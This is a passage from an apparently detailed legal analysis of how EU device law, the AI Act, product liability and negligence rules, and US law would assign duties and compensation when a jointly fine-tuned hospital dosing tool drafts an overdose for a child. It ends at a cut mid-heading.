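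The manufacturer must run a quality management system, which is a set of procedures for designing, testing and changing the device. The system must also cover suppliers, so if the company is the manufacturer, it may have to audit how hospital C prepares its records.

The manufacturer also needs clinical evidence that the device is safe and performs as intended. For the dosing tool, this evidence could come from comparing its drafts with doses that pharmacists have confirmed. A good average result across all patients would be weak evidence that the tool works for children who take rarely prescribed drugs.

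After release, the manufacturer must collect information on how the device performs in use and report serious incidents to the authorities, normally within 15 days of learning of them, or within 10 if a patient died or unexpectedly suffered a serious decline in health. The company could meet the deadline only if hospital E promptly told it about the child. Use of EUDAMED, the EU's device database, became mandatory in May 2026, according to the law firm Arthur Cox's *Medtech Regulatory and Compliance*.

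### The exemption for devices made in-house

Article 5(5) of the regulation frees a health institution from most of these duties when it makes a device for its own use. The device needs no certificate from a notified body, but it must still meet the regulation's general safety and performance requirements. A health institution is an organisation whose main purpose is to treat patients or promote public health, so a hospital qualifies and an outside AI company does not. The exemption has eight conditions, some of which the Commission wants to relax:

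| Current condition | Proposal of December 2025 |
|---|---|
| (a) The institution does not transfer the device to another legal entity | Would allow transfer to another health institution if public health, patient safety or patient health justifies it, or for a public health emergency |
| (b) It makes and uses the device under an appropriate quality management system | No change |
| (c) It justifies in writing why no equivalent device on the market meets its patients' specific needs well enough | Would let it go on making and using its own device for up to ten years after learning of an equivalent |
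| (d) It gives the authority information on request about the device's use, with a justification | Would tie the justification to (a) and (c) |
| (e) It publishes a declaration with its name, the device's identity and any safety requirements the device does not fully meet | No change |
| (f) It documents how and where it makes the device, and the device's design, performance and purpose | Would require only enough detail for the authority to check the safety requirements |
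| (g) It ensures that every device matches this documentation | Would remove the condition |
| (h) It reviews experience from clinical use and corrects problems | Would also make a receiving institution report incidents to the one that transferred the device |

The exemption also excludes devices made on an industrial scale. This criterion fits manufactured goods better than software, which anyone can copy for free, but five installations would hardly count as industrial scale.

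A competent hospital can meet most of these conditions with careful paperwork. Condition (c) is harder because it depends on what companies sell. If a company starts selling a certified dosing tool, the hospital has to show that its patients need something the tool does not offer. Showing that its own model costs less would not be enough.

### The ban on transfer

Condition (a) probably rules out the exemption for the five-hospital network. The company is a separate legal entity that sends the finished tool to five others. Even if hospital A took over the company's work, it would be transferring the tool to B, C, D and E. It doesn't matter that all of them helped to train the model or that nobody pays for it.

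The hospitals could reply that the parameters they exchange are not a device. On this argument, parameters have no medical purpose until somebody builds them into a tool for patients, so each hospital receives only a component, as if it had downloaded an open model, and makes its own device from it. This seems sound for training updates and for unfinished versions that nobody uses in care. It is weak for the final model if the five tools differ only in their logos, because the hospitals trained those parameters specifically to draft doses. The argument would be more convincing if each hospital wrote its own software around the model, tested the result on its own patients and published its own declaration. Hospital E might then have found the wrong unit before a doctor saw it.

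If A to E are instead five sites of a single hospital trust, they can share the tool without transferring it to another legal entity, so the trust could use the exemption if it met the other conditions. The company's involvement still leaves some doubt, because the exemption covers devices made "within" health institutions and does not specify how much work a contractor may do. The trust would be safer if the company's engineers worked under the trust's quality system and on its servers.

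So the same parameters, trained on the same records, may be exempt in one case and need a certificate in the other. The rules differ because a single trust can order its staff at site C to open the records and can withdraw the tool from all five sites at once. Separate hospitals, by contrast, have agreed not to look at each other's data. But legal form is only a rough guide to control. A large trust with poor internal checks would face less outside scrutiny than five careful small hospitals.

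### The proposed reform

The proposal would let one health institution transfer a device to another if both keep it traceable. BioMed Alliance (2026), which represents European medical societies, supports this because software made in one institution can help patients in others. The hospital federation HOPE (2026) also sees progress but wants fewer formalities and would remove the public declaration in (e). Removing it would be unwise for shared models, because once a tool leaves the hospital that made it, the declaration may be the only public record of who made it and which safety requirements it does not meet.

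The new rule suits a hospital that finishes a tool and then gives it to a neighbour. To use the rule, the five hospitals would have to name one hospital, say A, as the maker. The company could not send the tool to hospitals under this rule because it is not a health institution. Each transfer would also need a justification. Saving money is unlikely to be enough, but a small hospital could argue that it sees too few patients to build a safe tool alone.

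None of this is law yet. The Council of the EU's June progress report, *Regulation to simplify rules on medical and in vitro diagnostic devices* (2026), shows that national governments had nearly finished a first reading but had no common position. The European Parliament's health committee has since approved a version that largely keeps the Commission's text, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. In late November, Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026) reported that the Parliament was due to vote in December. The ban on transfer remains in force until the Parliament and the Council agree on a final text.

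### The AI Act on top of device law

The AI Act treats an AI system as high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and the device needs a third-party assessment by a notified body. The law firm Taylor Wessing points out that this covers most AI devices, because only a narrow group is exempt from that assessment.

Manufacturers had hoped to avoid this double regulation. According to MedTech Europe's *AI Act deal lands* (2026), the industry association campaigned for a single set of rules under device law and won the Parliament's support, but the Council's position prevailed in the May 2026 deal on amending the AI Act. Medical devices therefore remain high-risk under the Act. The deal lets the Commission limit particular AI Act requirements where device law already imposes equivalent ones, but until it does, manufacturers have to meet both.

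The device reform could still reverse that result. The European Commission proposed moving the device regulations to a part of the AI Act's Annex I where only a few of the Act's provisions apply directly, and several governments support this. CPME (2026), which represents European doctors, opposes it because it would remove safeguards on human oversight, bias and performance drift (the gradual loss of accuracy after release). The TÜV-Verband, an association of German testing organisations, also warns of new risks to patients, though its members would lose work if the law required fewer independent checks. The doctors' objection is especially relevant to a jointly trained model because it can change every month.

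For now, the manufacturer is normally also the provider. Article 25(3) of the AI Act, in the European Commission's published text, applies when AI is a safety component of a product, such as the part of an infusion pump that detects an overdose. If the manufacturer releases that AI under its own name, it becomes the provider. The dosing tool is a device in itself, so the ordinary definition of a provider applies, with the same result. If the five separate hospitals release the tool under the company's name, the company has the duties of both manufacturer and provider.

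The single trust's tool falls under the in-house exemption and needs no third-party assessment, so on the wording of the AI Act it does not seem to be high-risk. An authority could object that tools of this class normally need an assessment, and that the exemption should not change whether they count as high-risk. If the literal reading is right, regulators would learn little about the tool unless they asked. Device law would require the trust to review the child's injury and correct the problem, but not to report the injury to regulators, although national rules may require more.

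### Hospital-made software in the United States

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices. In 2016 Congress excluded some decision-support software from the definition of a device. Two law firms' guides, Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) and Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), discuss the four criteria, which in outline are:

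1. The software does not analyse medical images, or signals from tests and sensors.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's records or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports the decisions of a health professional, not a patient.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that its maker does not intend them to rely primarily on it.

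The dosing tool seems to meet the first two conditions. The third has been a difficulty because the tool drafts one medication list instead of offering options. FDA revised its guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software*, in January 2026 and will now ease enforcement for some software that recommends a single diagnosis or treatment, according to the National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026). This is a decision not to enforce the law, and FDA could withdraw it.

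The fourth criterion is the hardest for a language model to meet. A doctor can compare a drafted dose with the published range, but that checks only the result, not the basis for it. The tool could display the child's weight and the guideline it relied on for the doctor to review, but the reasons a model displays may not be what produced the draft. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, note that the new guidance does not specifically mention AI, so the hospitals would have to work out how much explanation is enough.

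If the tool fails any of the criteria, it may be a device, and US law has no equivalent of Article 5(5) for hospitals. A narrower rule exempts licensed practitioners from registration if they make devices solely for their own practice. FDA's policy on medical apps takes a similar approach to a doctor who shares an app within a group practice, but not to one who promotes it to doctors elsewhere. A single trust could argue by analogy that its tool stays within one practice, though these rules were plainly written for individual doctors. If the hospitals are five separate institutions, the company that distributes the tool looks like an ordinary manufacturer. Legal form still matters less than in the EU, because software that meets all four criteria is not a device, regardless of who makes it or how many hospitals receive it.

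### Change plans for repeated joint training

A manufacturer that had to seek approval for every monthly version would probably stop updating its model. Since 2022, US law has let FDA approve a predetermined change control plan along with a device. The plan describes the intended changes, the procedure for retraining and testing, and the expected benefits and risks. The manufacturer can then make those changes without a new application. The EU proposal would introduce similar plans, which Solicitors Journal's *EU moves to reset medical devices regulation* describes as agreements between the manufacturer and its notified body. The EU plans would complement the AI Act's exception for planned changes.

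For the five-hospital network, the plan would have to include checks inside each hospital, because the company cannot see the records. Before every round, a program at each hospital could compare recorded doses with published ranges and stop training if any drug's doses were out by a factor of 100 or more. Someone at hospital C would then have had to look at the mixed-up units.

The plan also has to specify how to test each new version. Suppose the children's drug appears in one of every 10,000 notes. The chance that a random test set of 1,000 notes contains no case of it is

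$$\left(1 - \frac{1}{10{,}000}\right)^{1000} \approx 0.90$$

so nine out of ten such tests would miss the error completely. A fixed number of cases for every drug works much better. If the model gets the unit wrong in 10% of its drafts for this drug, 30 test cases will reveal at least one error with a probability of $1 - 0.9^{30}$, or about 96%. The company should repeat the whole test for every version, because C's influence on the drug grows over the rounds and a model that passes in January could fail in June.

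A hospital's weight also depends on which other hospitals take part in the round. Hospital C's weight rises from 10% to 13.3% if B misses a round, and to 16.7% if A does. A plan could set a maximum weight for each hospital and require postponing any round in which a hospital would exceed its maximum. With a limit of 15% for C, training could go ahead without B but not without A.

A single manufacturer can submit one such plan for the whole network. If each hospital were the manufacturer of its own copy, five plans would need approval. One reviewer might then reject a change that others approved, leaving the hospitals using different versions of a model they had trained together.

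## Who compensates an injured patient

If the parents of the child at hospital E claim compensation in the EU, they could rely on product liability or negligence. Under product liability, the maker of a defective product pays for the injury even if it took every care, while under negligence, a person or institution pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. Product liability suits joint fine-tuning better, because the parents only have to show that the finished dosing tool was unsafe. To win in negligence, they have to show who was careless, which is hard because the five hospitals have agreed not to look at each other's records.

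### Liability without fault from December 2026

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces product liability rules from 1985. It covers products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. (The original text had 9 December, which a correction changed in May 2026.) The injured person has to prove the damage, a defect and a causal link between them, but not carelessness. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Compensation covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property or data. A leak of patient records would not by itself give anyone a claim under these rules.

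The member states have to write the Directive into national law by 9 December, and many will be late. A summer survey by the law firm Reed Smith, *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve states had drafts, while Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no visible progress. Germany's parliament adopted its law on 8 October, according to *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026), an article on an Austrian technology blog. Austria had only a ministry's draft on 4 December.

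If a state has missed the deadline for transposing the Directive, the parents' position depends on whom they sue. Under settled EU case law, nobody can enforce an untransposed directive directly against a private company, but a claimant may be able to enforce it against a public body, which could include a public hospital. For a claim against the company, the national court would apply the old law and interpret it in line with the Directive as far as the old law's wording allows.

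The old rules also continue to apply to a tool that was already in use before the start date. The law firm Gibson Dunn warns in *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) that a substantial modification or update after that date may bring an older product under the new rules. The Directive's preamble supports this for substantial modifications, including those that result from an AI system's continuous learning, but gives less support for ordinary updates. A routine monthly round of training would probably leave an old tool under the old rules, but adding a kidney hospital to the network might bring it under the new ones.

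### Manufacturers of software

Software is now a product for this purpose, whether it runs on a hospital's own machines or in the cloud. A manufacturer is any natural or legal person who develops or makes the product, has it designed or made, presents itself as the manufacturer by putting its name on it, or makes it for its own use. This definition is wider than the AI Act's definition of a provider, which also depends on the name under which the tool is released. The company is a manufacturer because it developed the tool, and the five hospitals arguably are too, because they commissioned it.

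The hospitals may have a defence. A manufacturer is not liable if it proves that it neither placed the product on the market nor put it into service. If the company placed the tool on the market by delivering it to the hospitals, the hospitals did neither, because a product already on the market can no longer be "put into service". The parents could reply that a contractor's delivery to the clients who ordered the work is the last step of manufacturing, and that the hospitals put the tool into service when they first used it on a ward. That reply seems reasonable for a tool that exists only for these five hospitals, but it would be weaker if the company also sold the tool to others.

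If the company is outside the EU, its importer and its authorised representative in the EU are also liable, so the parents should not have to sue abroad.

Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control, and then supplies it or puts it into service, also counts as a manufacturer. Hacker and Holweg argue that whoever becomes the new provider under the AI Act should automatically become the new manufacturer under the Directive, so that both laws use the same concept of substantial modification. This would simplify matters for hospital E if it retuned its copy. But the Directive takes its test from whatever safety rules apply to the product, and for a dosing tool those include medical device law, so the two laws' tests may not match exactly.

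### Whether a hospital's contribution is a component

Hospital C did not write the tool's software, but it may have made part of the tool. The maker of a defective component is liable alongside the manufacturer of the whole product if the component made the product defective and the manufacturer built it in or agreed to its inclusion. The base-model supplier is the obvious example, though it would be liable only if the base model itself were defective. (A free and open-source model supplied outside any commercial activity falls outside the Directive, and the firm that builds it into a commercial product answers for its defects.)

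Under the European Union's directive, a component is any item, "whether tangible or intangible", any raw material or any related service that somebody integrates into a product or connects to it. Patient records could be an intangible item or, less literally, the raw material of a model. The directive's preamble gives the continuous supply of traffic data to a navigation system as an example of a related service, so a component can apparently consist of little more than data.

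The preamble, however, excludes information from the meaning of "product", along with the content of digital files such as e-books. The EU's Court of Justice took a similar view of the 1985 rules in *Krone* (2021). An Austrian newspaper had recommended leaving grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes, and a reader who followed the advice suffered a toxic reaction. The court held that the inaccurate advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. Hospital C's notes contain a similar kind of mistake. C also wrote them to treat its own patients, and they never left the building.

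Although the Directive excludes information from its definition of "product", information might still count as a "component", which is a wider term. A related service, for example, is a component even though a service is not a product. The hospital network also differs from the newspaper case, because the newspaper's reader acted on the advice directly, whereas the notes affected the model's behaviour through training.

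A training update is easier to classify as a component than the records behind it are, because C computes the update specifically for this tool, it has no other use, and the company builds it in. The update can still count as a component even though nobody can identify it inside the model after averaging, just as flour is a raw material of a loaf even when the baker has mixed flour from five mills. Charging nothing wouldn't help C much either, since the Directive covers free supply in the course of a commercial activity, and the preamble treats goods made for a publicly funded service as having an economic character.

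A court would probably accept the update as a component more readily than it would a dataset. Oddly, this means a hospital that keeps faulty records in-house and sends only updates might be liable as a component maker, while one that copies the same records to a custodian might not.

### The *Veedfald* case

A Danish dispute over a ruined kidney largely settled that product liability can apply to hospitals, not only to businesses that sell things. On 21 November 1990 Henning Veedfald was due to receive his brother's kidney at Skejby hospital. Staff removed the kidney and flushed it with a fluid to prepare it for transplant. The fluid was defective, an artery became blocked, and the kidney was unusable. The dispensary of another hospital, Århus District Hospital, had made the fluid for use at Skejby. The district of Århus owned and managed both hospitals.

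Veedfald claimed damages from the district, which refused. It argued that it had never put the fluid into circulation, because the fluid had stayed within the control of the dispensary and the doctors. It also argued that it had not made the fluid for an economic purpose, since public money paid for both hospitals. A regional court dismissed the claim in 1997. Veedfald appealed to Denmark's supreme court, which asked the EU's highest court to interpret the 1985 directive.

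The Court of Justice of the European Communities rejected both arguments in *Veedfald* (2001). It interpreted the exemptions from liability strictly. The exemption for products not put into circulation was mainly for cases in which someone other than the producer had taken the product out of the manufacturing process. It made no difference that the fluid had stayed under the hospitals' control, because a patient has to enter that sphere of control to receive treatment. The public funding made no difference either, because care paid for by taxpayers is not charity. The district had admitted that a private hospital would have been liable in the same circumstances.

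The judges let the Danish courts decide whether ruining the kidney counted as personal injury or damage to property, but the courts could not refuse all compensation because it was neither.

The new Directive adopts both main points. Its definition of a manufacturer includes anyone who makes a product for their own use, and its preamble mentions publicly funded services. A hospital trust that builds a dosing tool under device law's in-house exemption therefore still has to compensate a patient injured by a defect in the tool, even though no notified body had to check it.

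The judgment applies only partly to separately owned hospitals. It helps the parents argue that the product was put into circulation. The Court of Justice of the European Communities stated that it does not matter whether a third party, the hospital itself or a linked body made the product. A transfer between separate owners is also a clearer case of circulation than a delivery within one district. But the district was both the producer and the user, so Veedfald did not have to work out which hospital to sue. The judgment does not make hospital E liable for a product that somebody else made.

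The Court of Justice later confirmed this limit in *Dutrueux* (2011), where a heated mattress with a faulty temperature control had burned a 13-year-old boy during surgery at a French public hospital. The court held that a hospital that merely uses a defective product is not its producer and falls outside the 1985 directive. It also held that national law may still make the hospital pay without fault, as French law did. In states without such a rule, it therefore matters a great deal whether E is a manufacturer or only a user.

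### Disclosure and presumptions

To claim from the company, the parents have to show that the tool was defective and that the defect caused the injury. Articles 9 and 10 of the Directive make both easier to prove. The parents do not have to trace the wrong dose to hospital C.

If the parents present enough facts to make their claim plausible, the court must order the company to disclose the relevant evidence it has, as far as is necessary and proportionate. That could include test results, old versions of the model and the training log. The court can also require the company to present technical material in an understandable form. The company cannot disclose the individual updates, because it received them only in masked form, and the Directive does not regulate disclosure by third parties. The parents may therefore want to sue hospital C as well, partly to obtain its records.

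The court has to presume that the product was defective in any of these situations:

- The defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence that it was required to disclose.
- The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred.
- An obvious malfunction caused the damage in ordinary or foreseeable use.

The presumption about disclosure would not apply to individual updates the company does not have, because it concerns only evidence at the company's disposal. If a rule required the company to keep them, breaking that rule could itself lead to a presumption of defect. The parents' best chance is probably to argue that there was an obvious malfunction. The preamble's example is a glass bottle that explodes in normal use, and a thousandfold error in a child's dose seems about as obvious. The company might object that a draft is harmless until a doctor accepts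 it. But it is foreseeable that a tired doctor would accept it, and the preamble counts lapses of concentration as part of foreseeable use.

Once the parents establish a defect, the court presumes the causal link if the damage is typical of that defect. An overdose is a typical result of a tenfold or thousandfold dosing error. If the case is so complex that proof would still be excessively difficult, the parents only need to show that a defect, or a causal link, is likely. The preamble lists machine learning as a possible source of such difficulty, and under it a claimant does not have to explain how the AI works. The defendant may rebut any of these presumptions.

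National laws may vary here. According to Reed Smith, the Finnish and Swedish proposals use less demanding language than "excessive difficulties", and it is doubtful whether the Directive permits that.

A claim against hospital C would be harder, because the parents would need to show that C's update was defective and that it made the tool defective. Article 10 refers to the defectiveness of "the product", so unless an update is itself a product, C could argue that the presumptions do not apply to its update. If that argument succeeded, the parents would again have to trace the tool's defect to C's update.

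### Defences

Under Article 11(1)(f), a component maker escapes liability if the fault lies in the design of the whole product or in the instructions its manufacturer gave. Hospital C might use this defence, arguing that a well-designed tool would have compared every draft with published dose ranges. That is a fair criticism of the company, but C's update was still faulty because it taught the model the wrong unit. The defence fits much better where two hospitals each keep correct records in different units and the model mixes them up. Neither hospital's contribution is then faulty, and the company should have designed the training to convert the units.

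Article 11(1)(g) protects a modifier whose change did not affect the part of the product that contained the defect. If hospital E had retuned its copy, it would want to prove that the error was there before. Hacker and Holweg suggest keeping the unmodified model and giving it the same input. If the company's version also drafts the wrong dose, E has good evidence that its own training did not cause the error. It is less certain whether a neural network has "parts" in the required sense, because further training may change parameters that serve many purposes. A separate adapter would make E's argument easier. This defence could make E's liability narrower than its duties as a new provider under the AI Act.

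A company that releases a safe tool and makes it defective with a later update cannot defend itself by arguing that the defect arose after release. Article 11(2) removes that defence for defects caused by software, updates or substantial modifications within the manufacturer's control, and the manufacturer keeps control for as long as it can supply updates.

The company could also argue in its defence that nobody could have discovered the defect given the state of scientific and technical knowledge. The test is the most advanced knowledge accessible, whether or not the company had it. A few dozen test cases for the drug would probably have revealed the wrong unit. The defence would be more plausible for stranger effects of fine-tuning, such as ordinary examples that weaken a model's refusals, but it becomes less plausible with every published experiment. Finland's draft keeps the country's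 long-standing exclusion of this defence, so the company could not use it there.

### Negligence by the doctor, the hospital and the participants

The Directive leaves national negligence law in place, so the parents can rely on both the Directive and negligence law. Negligence law matters most for claims against parties that might not count as manufacturers, especially hospitals C and E.

The doctor at E had a duty to check the draft as a competent doctor would. Accepting a thousandfold overdose looks careless, although "50 mg" differs from "50 µg" by only one character and the tool may have been right on the previous thousand lists. A court would probably still expect a doctor who prescribes a children's drug to know its usual dose or look it up. The parents can normally claim from E as the doctor's employer.

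E also has its own duties. It chose the tool and decided how many lists a doctor should check in an hour. It could have had a pharmacist review high-risk drugs, and it could have tested the tool on its own past prescriptions for children before using it on the wards. None of this required access to C's records. If E's managers gave the doctor twenty seconds per list, the hospital's negligence may be more serious than the doctor's.

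Whether hospital C owed a duty to a patient it had never met is more debatable. C knew that the other four hospitals would use the model on patients, so harm to a child at E was foreseeable. But C did not release the tool and might reasonably have expected the company to test for gross dosing errors. The standard of care is also unclear. Suppose everyone at C knew that a bare number next to this drug meant micrograms. The notes would then be safe for C's own patients but dangerous as training data. A court could find that C kept its records properly but was careless in training a shared model on them without checking the units. Hospital B, which had no records of the drug, could be negligent only in how it handled testing and release.

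Hacker and Holweg expect courts to use the AI Act's requirements as a guide to what reasonable care means, perhaps even for systems outside the high-risk category. They also argue that breaking the Act can itself support a claim in countries such as Germany, the Netherlands and Austria, where a person can sue over the breach of a law that protects individuals. They think the Act clearly qualifies because it aims to protect health, safety and fundamental rights. They may be too confident, since broad aims in a preamble do not show that every duty in a law protects individual patients. A breach of the high-risk duties also cannot support a claim over a dosing tool until those duties apply in August 2028.

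A European proposal on AI liability would have made negligence claims easier to prove, but the European Commission withdrew it. Interest in such rules has since revived. Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, discussed the gaps left by the withdrawal with Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reported that lawmakers were divided over bringing such rules back.

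### When nobody can show whose data caused the error

Negligence normally requires proof that the injury would not have happened without the defendant's carelessness. As described earlier, this test can clear two hospitals that each taught the model the same mistake. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, addresses this by counting each of several acts as a cause if each would have been enough by itself to produce the injury. If C and D both trained on mixed-up units, neither could deny causation by arguing that the other's training would have caused the injury anyway.

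Liability is harder to assign if two hospitals were careless but only one of them caused the error, and nobody can tell which. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters in California negligently fired towards a third man, and a pellet hit him in the eye. The court required each hunter to prove that the pellet was not his, and since neither could, both were liable. The same rule would suit a claim against hospitals C and D if both had kept careless records of the drug and nobody could tell from the masked log whose records caused the error. It would not suit a claim against all five hospitals, because both hunters were negligent, whereas hospital B had no records of the drug and so could not have been careless with them.

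In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), Judith Sindell could not identify which of about 200 companies had made the DES her mother had taken. The drug was given to pregnant women and later caused cancer in some of their daughters. California's supreme court allowed Sindell to recover damages from each manufacturer in proportion to its market share, unless the manufacturer proved that it could not have made the pills her mother took.

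A lawyer might want to replace market shares with training weights, so that A paid 40% and C 10%. That would be a mistake. The pills were interchangeable, so a company's market share was a fair estimate of the risk it had created. The hospitals' records are not interchangeable, and C's influence on its drug can far exceed its 10% weight. Hospital A could also search its records and prove that it had never mixed up the units. Once every innocent hospital had done this, only C would remain, and the parents would no longer need the doctrine. (The Dutch supreme court went further in its own DES case in 1992, and held that each manufacturer could be liable for the whole loss.)

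In *Fairchild v Glenhaven Funeral Services* (2002), workers had developed mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lung, after several employers negligently exposed them to asbestos. No one could prove whose asbestos had caused the disease. Britain's House of Lords held that it was enough for each employer to have materially increased the risk. A hospital that trains on careless records also increases a risk, but British courts have kept this exception to the usual rules of causation narrow. The cause was uncertain in *Fairchild* because of the limits of medical science, whereas in the hospital network it is uncertain mostly because of the network's design and the cost of retraining. A judge might well ask why the patient should bear the consequences of either, but might also prefer to order the retraining test.

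In *Barker v Corus* (2006), the House of Lords held each employer in such a case liable only for its own share of the loss. Parliament reversed that result within months, but only for mesothelioma. A child with a dosing injury who relied on *Fairchild* might therefore still be unable to recover an insolvent hospital's share.

American courts sometimes hold the members of a joint enterprise responsible for one another's negligence, which would avoid the question of which hospital caused the injury. The usual test requires an agreement, a common purpose, a shared financial interest and an equal right to control the enterprise. The five hospitals have an agreement and a common purpose. They might share a financial interest if they sold the model, but probably not if each only wants a better tool. Control is the biggest obstacle, because B had no power over C's records, though it may have had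 an equal vote on releasing the model. If a court applied the doctrine, B would pay for C's mistake, and other hospitals would have a good reason not to join such networks.

In the EU, the parents can avoid most of these difficulties by suing the company as manufacturer. The doctrines matter more when the company has no money or when the parties later divide the cost of compensation.

### AI as a product in the United States

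US product liability is mostly state law, and courts disagree about whether software is a product. In *Rodgers v. Christie* (2020), a federal appeals court held that an algorithm that scored defendants' risk before trial was not a product under New Jersey law, partly because information, guidance and recommendations are not products. A court could reject a product liability claim over a tool that drafts medication lists for the same reason.

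A federal judge in Florida took a different approach in May 2025, in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia had sued over the death of her 14-year-old son, who killed himself after long exchanges with a chatbot. The judge allowed product liability claims to proceed if they concerned defects in the app's design rather than the ideas its answers expressed. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so the case produced no appeal ruling. The distinction would probably help a patient who complained that the dosing tool had no range check. It is less clear how the distinction would apply to a wrong number in a draft, because the number is both the tool's output and the defect.

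Many states also treat hospitals as providers of services, not sellers of products. In *Cafazzo v. Central Medical Health Services* (1995), Pennsylvania's supreme court refused to hold a hospital strictly liable for a defective jaw implant used in surgery. The result is nearly the opposite of *Veedfald*, although the Pennsylvania hospital had not made the implant. A US patient injured at hospital E would therefore be more likely to sue E for negligence, and the company for both negligence and strict liability. If the FDA had approved the tool through its strictest procedure, federal law might block many of the claims against the company.

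Legislators have begun to fill the gaps. Since January 2026, California's AB 316 has prevented defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. "Modified" could plausibly include a hospital that trains a joint model. The law leaves other defences available, so hospital C could still argue that its records did not cause the error. The AI LEAD Act, which US Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would classify AI systems as products and create a federal right to sue over them. It would also treat a deployer that substantially modifies a system much like its developer.

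### A loss of EUR 900,000

Suppose the child's loss is EUR 900,000, and a court finds the company 50% at fault, hospital C 30% and hospital E 20%. Their shares are EUR 450,000, EUR 270,000 and EUR 180,000. Hospital C is insolvent and pays nothing.

Under joint and several liability, the parents can claim the full EUR 900,000 from the company or from E, whichever is easier. Whoever pays then seeks recourse from the other. They still have to divide C's missing share, and one common method is to do so in proportion to their own fault, here 5 to 2:

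$$270{,}000 \times \tfrac{5}{7} \approx 192{,}857 \qquad\qquad 270{,}000 \times \tfrac{2}{7} \approx 77{,}143$$

Under purely proportionate liability, each party owes only its own share, and nobody covers C's.

| | Share of fault | Pays if liability is joint and several (EUR) | Pays if liability is proportionate (EUR) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company | 50% | 642,857 | 450,000 |
| Hospital C (insolvent) | 30% | 0 | 0 |
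| Hospital E | 20% | 257,143 | 180,000 |
| Loss left with the child | | 0 | 270,000 |

Article 12 of the Directive makes everyone who is liable under its rules jointly and severally liable. Article 13 adds that a third party's act or omission does not reduce a manufacturer's liability. The company therefore owes the child the whole EUR 900,000, even if E's doctor was careless and E is liable only in negligence. The percentages affect only how the parties later divide that sum among themselves. A court could reduce the award if the injured person was at fault, but a child in hospital is very unlikely to have been.

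Article 15 prevents the company from limiting its liability to the child by contract. If its agreement with the hospitals capped damages at EUR 100,000, or made doctors responsible for every dose, that clause would not affect the parents' claim. National law cannot set a cap either.

Some US states keep joint and several liability, some have abolished it for most claims, and others apply it only above a certain share of fault. In Texas, a defendant generally owes the whole loss only if it is more than 50% responsible. The company in this example is exactly 50% responsible, so it would pay only its own share and the child would lose EUR 270,000.

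The case for joint and several liability seems strong in a network like this one. The company and the hospitals chose each other and could have asked about one another's finances first, whereas the child chose none of them. Hospitals can fairly object that such liability may be harsh on a minor contributor. If the company were also insolvent, E would have to pay EUR 900,000 despite bearing only 20% of the fault. The Directive allows but does not require states to set up compensation schemes, preferably without public money, for victims who have no solvent party to pay them.

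Under Article 14, a party that has paid compensation has the right to pursue the others who are liable under the Directive, but national law determines how. German law, for example, spreads an insolvent party's share over the rest. Without such a rule, if E had paid the parents first, E would recover EUR 450,000 from the company and bear the other EUR 450,000, two and a half times its own share.

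States may also limit recourse against small software firms. Article 12(2) upholds a contract in which a manufacturer promises not to seek recourse from a small company that supplied defective software for its product. The law firm Covington's blog, Inside Privacy, reported in June that Germany's and Slovakia's drafts left this rule out. The German government considered the rule unnecessary because ordinary contract law already allows such promises.

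Even if hospital C were solvent, the company would have to prove C's part in the error before it could recover EUR 270,000. The presumptions in Article 10 are meant for people who claim compensation for an injury, and may not help one defendant against another. The parents won their case without C's dated records or a version of the model trained without C, but the company would need one or the other.

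## What the rules for sharing patient data offer as precedents

Hospitals shared patient records long before they trained models together, so lawmakers and industry bodies have already divided responsibility among institutions that cannot watch one another. EU data protection law does this with rules for joint controllers, while US health-data exchanges use contracts that give every member the same core terms. Both approaches have been tested in disputes, and parts of both could be useful for joint fine-tuning.

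### Joint controllers and the patient's free choice

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) places most of its duties on the controller, the body that decides why and how to process personal data. When two or more bodies decide this together, they are joint controllers, and Article 26 requires them to agree on who will carry out which duties. One might answer patients who ask to see their records while another handles security. They must make the essence of the arrangement available to patients and may name a single contact point. But under Article 26(3), a patient can exercise their rights against any of the joint controllers, whatever the controllers have agreed.

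Article 82 takes the same approach to compensation. Under paragraph 4, every controller or processor (a body that handles data on a controller's instructions) that is responsible for the damage owes the patient the whole sum. Under paragraph 5, whoever pays it can recover the others' shares from them. Suppose the five hospitals had not used secure aggregation, the company had left their updates on an open server, and hospital C had forgotten to remove names from its notes. A patient whose diagnosis leaked and who lost EUR 5,000 as a result could claim all of it from C. If the company was 70% responsible, C could then recover EUR 3,500 from it.

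Under paragraph 3, Hospital B would pay nothing if it proved that it was not in any way responsible for the leak. In *Krankenversicherung Nordrhein* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice held that liability under Article 82 depends on fault, but that the controller has to disprove fault. Product liability is harsher because it applies without fault.

These rules would do little for the child at hospital E. The model learned the wrong unit from other patients' records, and the child's data played no part in the training. The parents could argue that the drafted medication list was inaccurate personal data about their child, which the GDPR forbids. But hospital E alone decided to run the tool on the child's notes, so they would probably have a claim only against E. Another law could still copy the GDPR's pattern.

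### How the Court of Justice divides joint control

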